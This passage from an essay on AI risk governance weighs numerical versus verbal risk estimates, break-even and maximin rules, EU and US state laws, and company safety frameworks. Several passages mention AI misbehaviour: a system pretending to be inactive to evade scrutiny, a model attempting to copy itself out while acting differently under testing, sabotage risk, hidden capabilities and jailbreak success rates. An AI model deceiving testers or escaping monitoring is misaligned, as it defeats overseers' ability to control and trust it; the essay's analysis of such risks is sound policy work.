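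The Metaculus post also argues that numbers are clearer than words, although its example contains a mistake. In the example, one person puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million, but would raise her estimate to one in 1,000 if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. She gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of the attack followed by a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe alone makes the risk one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. To be consistent, she could raise her estimate to at most one in 10,000 after an attack. The mistake supports the post's main point, since nobody could have found it if she had said only that the risk was "negligible" now and would be "worrying" after an attack.

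The law professor Matthew Tokson defends rough numbers differently. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024), he divides the path to extinction into parts that have precedents. AI systems already surpass people at chess and other narrow tasks. Some have behaved in ways their designers did not intend, including one that learned to pretend it was inactive to avoid researchers' scrutiny. Humans and invasive animals have driven less capable species to extinction. He says a forecaster need only estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results.

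He gives no probabilities for the parts, though, and it is hard to see how to get them from these precedents. To calculate a frequency from extinct species, a forecaster would have to decide whether to count all the species that humans have encountered, only those that competed with us, or only those that could plan a response. Carlsmith's reviewers had a similar list of steps and still disagreed enormously. The precedents are better evidence that each step is plausible, a judgment Miller would let an expert make.

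### Replies that defend only precaution

The first half of Tokson's article would hold even if every estimate of AI risk were worthless. He argues that governments don't have to wait for precise probabilities before they act, and that Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about controversial beliefs would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification under uncertainty, though he concedes that AI is more uncertain than these.

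This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that uncertainty justifies doing nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold that view. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They disagree with Tokson about costly restrictions on AI development, and supporters of a costlier restriction need to say more about how likely the danger is.

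Tokson also relies on a number, writing that a majority of AI experts put the probability of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, at most a bare majority did, depending on how the question was worded.

Yoshua Bengio faces a similar difficulty in replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare some arguments about AI risk to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers that the median AI researcher gave a probability of 5%, which is not tiny. This reply works only if the 5% estimate is informative. Bengio thinks it is to some extent, much as people give some weight to economists' long-term predictions, but not enough to determine policy alone. He relies more on the non-numerical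 argument that superintelligent AI is plausible, that it could acquire dangerous goals in several ways, and that nobody knows how to control it.

Some arguments for precaution need only a lower bound on the risk. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a forum post, argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. This argument holds whether the true chance is 2% or 40%. But a sceptic who thinks the chance is one in a million will reject the 1% bound, so those making the argument still have to defend that number.

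### What a plant has to fall back on

Engineers who skip QRA usually have something else to rely on. Developers of advanced AI have much less:

| Substitute for a calculation | Chemical plant | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design codes | Rules based on past accidents specify, for example, how thick a vessel's wall must be | Nobody designs the system's internal logic by hand, so there is little for such a code to specify |
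| Operating experience | Companies may have run the same type of unit for decades | Developers replace their systems within months |
| Bounded worst case | The amount of chemical on the site limits how far the harm can reach | Experts do not agree on any limit short of extinction |
| Distance | Planners can keep houses away from the hazard | A system with internet access can affect computers anywhere |

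Touzet and colleagues examined risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that a system must meet however unlikely an accident is. AI developers would struggle to meet equivalent requirements because they cannot yet prove how their systems will behave. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI that developers can verify is safe.

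An engineer who leaves out an unvalidated factor can replace it with a cautious assumption, such as that escaping gas always ignites. A regulator could not sensibly default to assuming that an AI catastrophe is certain, which would require her to ban the technology, or that it is impossible, which would mean ignoring the risk.

A desert gas plant therefore loses much less by refusing to calculate than an AI company does. The plant still has its safety distance, while the company has only the same expert judgments without figures. The lack of an alternative doesn't make the figures more reliable, so it is a reason to take precautions and develop better substitutes, not to trust the estimates. This argument also applies less to modest uses of AI. A system that can only sort invoices has a bounded worst case, and its owner may not need to estimate catastrophic risk at all.

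### When a bound is enough

A regulator can sometimes act on a rough estimate by asking how likely the danger would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile. Suppose that a measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance, p, of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Each year it prevents an expected loss of half of p times $1 trillion. It breaks even when:

0.5 × p × $1,000 billion = $1 billion

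p = 0.002, or 0.2%

The regulator should adopt the measure on expected cost if every credible estimate is above 0.2% a year, even when some experts say 1% and others 20%, and reject it if every credible estimate is below 0.2%. The break-even probability, here 0.2% a year, is the cost of the measure divided by the product of the loss and the share of the risk that the measure removes.

Sunstein recommends this method when uncertainty is "bounded", meaning that analysts can give a range but not say which values inside it are more likely. In one of his examples, a regulation costs $100 million and would bring benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the regulator can go ahead without knowing any probabilities.

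The break-even point depends heavily on the other assumptions. For a measure costing $1 billion a year:

| Loss | Share of the risk removed | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 50% | One in 500 |
| $1 trillion | 1% | One in 10 |
| $80 trillion | 50% | One in 40,000 |
| $600 trillion | 50% | One in 300,000 |

The $80 trillion in the third row is the cost of 800 million deaths, a tenth of humanity, at $100,000 each. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100, and AI specialists gave 12%. Spread evenly over the years, those are about one in 3,700 and one in 600 a year. The specialists' estimate is about six times higher, but both are far above the break-even point of one in 40,000, so the two groups could agree to adopt the measure without settling their disagreement. They would still have to agree that it halves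 the risk. If it removed only 1% of the risk, the break-even point would be one in 800 a year, which is between their two estimates.

### Where break-even analysis fails

The method is inconclusive when credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. If they range from one in 100,000 to one in 100 a year, the measure in the first row of the table might be worth as little as 1/200 of its cost or as much as five times its cost. The regulator can look for a cheaper measure, which would have a lower break-even point, or wait for better information. Sunstein warns that waiting also has a downside, which the regulator may be unable to calculate without the information she is waiting for.

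Break-even analysis also requires someone to decide which estimates are credible. Narayanan and Kapoor think even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates. If the true risk were 100 times lower, it would be one in 370,000 a year, and neither of the measures guarding against an $80 trillion loss would break even. Break-even analysis can narrow a dispute about probabilities, but someone who rejects the whole range of estimates has no reason to accept the result.

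The method also fails if people cannot agree how much the loss is worth. The $600 trillion in the table is the American judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the loss from human extinction, and other estimates are far higher. Some people count everyone who might otherwise have been born, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability would justify almost any expense. Phillips-Robins calls this "fanaticism". He recommends distrusting any calculation that depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, and asking officials to make a convincing case in words as well.

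Even a good estimate of the most likely outcomes may be little help in estimating the worst ones. Phillips-Robins gives an example from the economist Martin Weitzman. Climate scientists gave a 90% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by two to five degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is little chance of more than six degrees, but if they have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme values are much more common, the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1%. Both curves fit the scientists' estimate for the two-to-five-degree range, but they imply very different expected losses.

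The cost of a measure can be as uncertain as the danger it addresses. A safeguard may have a known price, but a ban on advanced AI would also give up unknown future benefits. Sunstein imagines a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion or more, with no probabilities for either. A break-even calculation cannot help decide whether to ban such a technology. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, a ban would not be worthwhile even if it cost nothing.

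### Standards in between

A government could refuse to accept a risk estimate as proof that an AI system is safe and still use it to compare safeguards. Touzet and colleagues recommend risk models partly because the models help people rank scenarios and find the steps where AI adds most to the danger. But they also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise.

Suppose that monitoring would stop 60% of an AI system's attempts to copy itself to outside computers, and cutting its internet access would stop 90%. Cutting access would prevent one and a half times as many escapes, whether the system would make an attempt once a year or once in 1,000 years. As with two designs for a chemical plant, errors cancel out only if the options share them. If the system behaves differently when developers test the monitoring, the comparison could be wrong, because this would affect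 the 60% much more than the 90%. The comparison also doesn't show whether either safeguard makes the system safe enough.

Experts could also give conditional estimates, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe if AI progress is rapid and developers add no new safeguards, without saying how likely either condition is. Almost any estimate of AI risk depends on some condition of this kind. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader contrasts AI with an asteroid, whose chance of hitting the Earth astronomers can calculate by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equivalent baseline, because people create the risk, and the work that makes a system a good product also makes it easier to control. An estimate that does not state which safeguards it assumes is therefore hard to interpret. A low figure might mean that the danger is small, or that the forecaster expects governments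 to take strong action against it.

Conditional estimates are easier to check when the condition is likely to occur soon. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build a track record on them. But a milestone that is easy to check may not matter much. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

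Forecasters could also give orders of magnitude and explain the evidence behind them. They might write, "Between one in 10,000 and one in 100 a year, assuming present safeguards. The upper figure comes from expert judgment, and no data support the lower one." Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and say that policymakers should ignore surveys that report only a combined figure. A range this wide would still fail the strict standard, but it would be enough to justify a measure that breaks even at one in 40,000. A regulator could also see that the range does not settle whether to adopt a measure that breaks even at one in 500.

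None of these compromises gives a government enough confidence in the upper end of the range to declare an AI system safe. Missing scenarios and untested assumptions matter most at that end.

### Precaution without probabilities

A regulator who has no usable bounds needs another rule. American agencies have had to justify significant regulations by weighing costs against benefits since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) reports that experts have not agreed on a method for catastrophes whose probability nobody can quantify. She could treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the answer would then depend on how she lists them. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" get 50% each, but splitting the second into "great benefits" and "modest benefits" lowers the chance of catastrophe to a third.

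Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein describes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either receive $100 or get shot, and with option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B seems the obvious choice.

The example works because it meets three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set out. You cannot assign reliable probabilities, you care little about the extra $50, and being shot is unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Advanced AI plausibly meets all of these conditions except caring little about the gains, because people who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about the benefits a ban would take away. A cheap safeguard meets that condition more easily, but then the rule adds little, since hardly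 anybody would refuse to pay a trivial sum to avoid a possible catastrophe.

Maximin can even reject a good safeguard. The $1 billion measure halves the chance of a $1 trillion disaster but does not eliminate it. The worst outcome is a loss of $1 trillion without the measure, and $1 trillion plus the $1 billion already spent with it. Read literally, maximin therefore rules out the measure, however likely the disaster is. Tokson uses the rule to support regulation that *reduces* a catastrophic risk, but maximin favors a policy only if it makes the worst outcome less bad. Phillips-Robins similarly argues that no pandemic policy rules out the worst case, so maximin provides no basis for choosing among them.

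A broader precautionary principle, which requires governments to avoid any action that might cause a catastrophe, has the opposite problem. It can forbid every option when acting and not acting could both end in disaster. An advanced AI system might escape human control, but banning it might leave the world without a treatment for the next pandemic. Research on dangerous viruses could prevent a pandemic or start one.

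Defenders of the principle can reply that some of these disasters are too far-fetched to count. Phillips-Robins answers that deciding which ones are far-fetched requires a view about probability, which the principle was meant to avoid. Deciding whether a leak is "reasonably foreseeable", in Miller's phrase, also requires such a view. Both approaches need some judgment of how likely an event must be to count, though not a precise figure.

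Economists have also objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with an infinite aversion to risk. In an example from Phillips-Robins, a new heart drug would probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug. Sunstein thinks this objection fails when nobody can assign any probabilities, because the regulator then has no low probability to ignore. But he also thinks such cases are rare and regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

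In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions. In 2024 he suggested asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. A regulator can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. She might reject a technology that offers a small convenience but could kill millions, and accept one that offers enormous benefits and whose worst case is a $10 million loss. Sunstein notes that earlier writers' examples of when to apply maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

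For the hardest cases, he concludes that no simple rule works. If a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting would be unwise, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, and if people take too many precautions, "well, so be it." This is easy to accept when the precaution is a $1 billion safeguard. But a long ban on advanced AI could mean forgoing treatments that would have saved millions of lives, and such a ban seems hard to justify without some view of how likely the catastrophe is.

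## What do AI laws and company policies require when no reliable number exists?

The main AI safety rules in Europe, California and New York do not require developers to give a numerical probability of catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice requires an estimate but allows it to be expressed in words, while the two state laws require large developers to publish their methods and summarise their results. Developers' own policies mostly replace probability with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company must strengthen an AI model's safeguards. These thresholds still depend on judgments about how likely harm is, which companies rarely express in numbers.

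### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or security. Developers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show compliance. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake were among the experts who led work on its safety chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

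Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code identifies the risks and writes scenarios for each. It then does risk modelling, which means tracing the pathways by which the harm could happen. This is similar to drawing an engineer's event tree, but the company does not have to put a probability on every branch. Next, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows this estimate to be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and one of its examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

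A qualitative estimate is therefore enough. But the Code does not define "unlikely", so one company could use the word for a 1% chance and another for a 20% chance. Companies must also use estimation methods that are at least "state of the art". If numerical models such as SaferAI's came to count as state of the art, a company might have to explain why it had written only "unlikely". For now, it could reply that nobody has validated those models.

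The company decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing its model with a series of risk tiers. It must define each tier by what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company also needs a safety margin that allows for tests underestimating the model's abilities, people bypassing the safeguards, and how accurate similar assessments have been. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

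According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies compare their risk estimates with the predefined tiers. An estimate such as "unlikely, high impact" is hard to compare with a tier defined by a list of abilities, because the two have no common scale. The Code leaves the company to decide what level of risk is "acceptable" and to explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. The Dutch government, by contrast, limits the risk to one in a million a year for homes near chemical plants.

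Companies must also forecast when they will build a model that reaches the next tier, and the Code suggests expressing this as a time range or probability distribution. Such forecasts are much easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe, because they can be compared with the date when a model actually reaches that tier.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety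 and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definition. Neither law specifies how probable an incident must be for the risk to be "material".

Neither law requires the company to give a probability. Both require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how they test whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk" and what they do about that risk. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A company could apparently meet these duties by explaining its tests and reporting that the model did not reach the company's threshold for biological weapons.

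The company's own threshold then has some legal force, because both laws require the company to comply with its published framework. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies do rewrite their policies. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

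Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may discourage companies from publishing figures. If a company published a risk of 0.1% and a prosecutor found an internal estimate of 5%, the company would have to explain the difference. Proving that the word "low" was false would be much harder. The laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest estimate should be safe, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer a word like "low" to a number.

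New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The earlier version would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version omits this risk threshold, which was stated in words rather than as a number.

As of December 2026, the three texts compare like this:

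| Text | Must the company estimate the probability? | Who decides what risk is acceptable? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, in figures or words | The company, which must justify its decision to the EU's AI Office | Published in July 2025; voluntary |
| SB 53 | No | The company | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | No | The company | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has already opened its registration portal and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says an Illinois law that takes effect at the same time adds a requirement for independent audits. Auditors can check whether a company followed its procedures without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

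The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) named New York's and California's as possible targets.

### From a test score to a safeguard

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from AI would be "intolerable". They could base these thresholds on a model's capabilities or on estimates of the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that the companies that had set thresholds based them on capabilities, and that none appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk because a tester can watch a model succeed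 or fail at a task.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the company's policy. The policy required those safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In one test, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 scored about 63%.

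| Step | What Anthropic did | What it had to assume about likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Compared volunteers' written plans | People who write better plans are more likely to succeed in a laboratory |
| Threshold | Treated the model as if it might have reached the threshold | Enough people would try for the model's help to matter |
| Safeguards | Added filters that block dangerous answers, and protected the model's files against theft | Few attackers would get past the filters or steal the files |
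| Release | Made the model available to the public | The remaining risk was low enough |

The test provides a number only for the first row. A 2.5-fold improvement in written plans could greatly increase the risk of an attack if many people want to carry one out and planning is what stops them, but could hardly increase it if they usually fail in the laboratory. Adding safeguards can be sensible either way, because filters cost far less than an epidemic. Releasing the model is harder to defend without some view of the remaining risk.

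### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a type of danger only if, among other conditions, it could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This applies Miller's distinction between plausible and probable accidents to AI. The framework's "High" and "Critical" levels describe capability, not probability. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

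On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity risk, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

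OpenAI could truthfully say it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical whether the chance was 2% or 60%. Tests can never rule out a capability with complete certainty, so OpenAI must have had in mind some probability below which it would have ignored the possibility, but the phrase doesn't specify it. Being unable to rule out the capability was still enough to justify the pause if a few weeks' delay would do little harm compared with the harm OpenAI feared.

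The rule is cautious, like assuming that escaping gas always ignites, because doubt about the model's abilities leads to more protection. But companies cannot treat doubt about the safeguards the same way. If OpenAI had waited until it could rule out anyone getting round Astra's restrictions, it could never have released the model. To decide on release, it needed to judge how likely the safeguards were to fail and whether that likelihood was acceptable, and it could not determine either from a capability level.

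### What "very low" means

Anthropic also rates the risk that its own models will act against people's intentions. In a 2025 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it rated the risk that autonomous actions by a misaligned model would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. This describes the event fairly clearly but leaves the size of the risk unclear, because "very low" has no agreed range of probabilities, unlike "very likely" in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

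METR reviewed Anthropic's report and broadly agreed with its conclusion. Outside review is valuable because reviewers may notice a weak argument, but two groups can both call a risk "very low" and still disagree about its size.

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models. Readers can't tell from this comparison in words whether the risk has doubled or risen a hundredfold. If each new model is a little riskier than the last, a company could keep calling the risk "very low" without noticing that it had passed a level it would once have rejected.

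### What a safety case can supply

The 2025 report resembles a safety case, the kind of written argument that British offshore operators must submit. Google DeepMind's policy also relies on safety cases. Once the company believes a model has reached one of its capability thresholds, it can make the model generally available only after a governance body has judged the safety case adequate.

A safety case does not need probabilities if it shows that a model cannot cause the harm. If a model cannot complete even the easiest step of a cyberattack, despite testers' best efforts to help it, the company has little need to estimate how many criminals would use the model. This argument no longer holds once the model can do most of the steps, and the company then has to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour.

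Those arguments usually leave some doubt, and words do not show how the doubts combine. Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Suppose that means 80% confidence in each claim. If the claims are independent, there is a 4% chance that both are false. If a single mistake, such as overlooking the model's ability to deceive its testers, would make both false, the chance could be as high as 20%.

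A catastrophe would also require an opportunity and a failure of the company's other defences, so neither figure is the risk of one. Anthropic added an analysis of nine specific routes to harm because it did not think the two claims were sufficient alone. But to follow the argument from "moderately confident" to "very low", a reader has to estimate how likely those further failures are.

Critics can challenge a particular claim in a safety case, ask for better evidence, or point out that the list of routes is incomplete. The EU Code also requires companies to describe what conditions would invalidate their justification, so an outsider can tell when the company should reconsider. None of this shows whether a model is "safe enough" unless somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable.

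### Setting the acceptable risk first

Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator or company start by setting a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Analysts would then model how that harm could occur and work out which capabilities would push the risk above the threshold and which safeguards would keep it below. The results would set the capability thresholds and the required safeguards. American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similar way to decide what safety measures are adequate.

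Suppose a regulator wants no AI model to raise the yearly chance that a cyberattack blacks out a whole region by more than 0.2 percentage points. (All figures in this example are invented.) Analysts think 200 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance is therefore 0.2%, and a model would reach the limit if it doubled each group's chance of success. The model's developer would then look for test tasks that indicate a doubling. If safeguards kept the model away from four groups in five, the developer could release a model that made the remaining groups six times as likely to succeed.

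The result depends heavily on the assumption that 200 groups make an attempt. If only 20 did, the model could make each of them 11 times as likely to succeed before it reached the limit, but if 1,000 did, it could make each only 1.2 times as likely.

For this reason, Koessler and colleagues, who call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable", recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when they decide whether to release a model. They say risk thresholds should inform where companies set the capability thresholds, but should not be the only basis for them. If a company also compares a risk estimate directly with its limit, as aviation does, the result should inform the decision but not be the only basis for it. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

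A capability threshold derived from a risk estimate is no more reliable than the estimate. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold will be in the wrong place, and it may look more scientific than it is. The main advantage of deriving thresholds this way is that people choose the acceptable risk before they know the test results. Koessler and colleagues think this would make it harder to rationalise whatever risk a finished model poses. It would also help companies spend their safety budgets consistently and update safeguards when better evidence arrives.

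Risk thresholds also create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Somebody also has to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to do this. None of the three texts in the table above sets a risk threshold.

The EU Code's risk tiers, which appeared a year after this proposal, are a partial version of it. A company must define its tiers by capabilities and explain how those tiers keep the risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues wanted a risk model to provide this link between capabilities and acceptable risk, but under the Code a company can explain it in words and never has to name a maximum probability.

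### The charge of false confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that AI companies' policies make the danger look better understood than it is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns about advanced AI, published the essay, but the three writers speak only for themselves. They reviewed policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or provided for "putting probabilities on anything". OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the versions reviewed.

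Collman and colleagues criticize companies for treating test results as if they showed everything a model can do. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or that the model hid the ability. To make this visible, they rewrote sentences from the companies' policies. Where Google DeepMind described its safeguards for models that "pose" risks of severe harm, they inserted "we assess to" before "pose".

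Collman and colleagues also object to leaving out dangers because nobody understands them well. In its policy, Anthropic mentioned that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues say a company could justify the omission by showing that the risk is below some percentage, but not by admitting ignorance. They want the company to publish estimates for every source of risk, including those nobody has thought of, even if some of the numbers are guesses.

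Collman and colleagues' criticism of the tests is convincing, and the EU Code's safety margin is partly a response to the same problem. Their demand for numbers is harder to meet. An estimate for dangers nobody has thought of would be like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, but without thousands of plant-years of experience to constrain it. Collman and colleagues also claim that established risk management requires a number even when it is a guess. NASA does publish such figures, but Britain withdrew its requirement for QRA on offshore platforms, partly because the numbers had made operators overconfident. A published guess of 0.5% might make an AI company overconfident too.

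Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid figures because an honest estimate would look reckless and frighten investors and politicians. Companies do have that incentive, but a company that could not estimate the risk would also leave out the figures. Meta gave this second reason in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), writing that the science of evaluation was not "sufficiently robust as to provide definitive quantitative metrics" for how risky a system is.

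That reason doesn't apply to everything a company could measure. In 2025, Anthropic reported that new filters had cut the success rate of a set of automated attempts to get round its safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Companies could publish similar figures for how often their monitoring misses a planted attack, or how much their tests underestimated earlier models. Outsiders could use them to check some of the assumptions behind a rating of "very low", even if the company never gave a probability of catastrophe.
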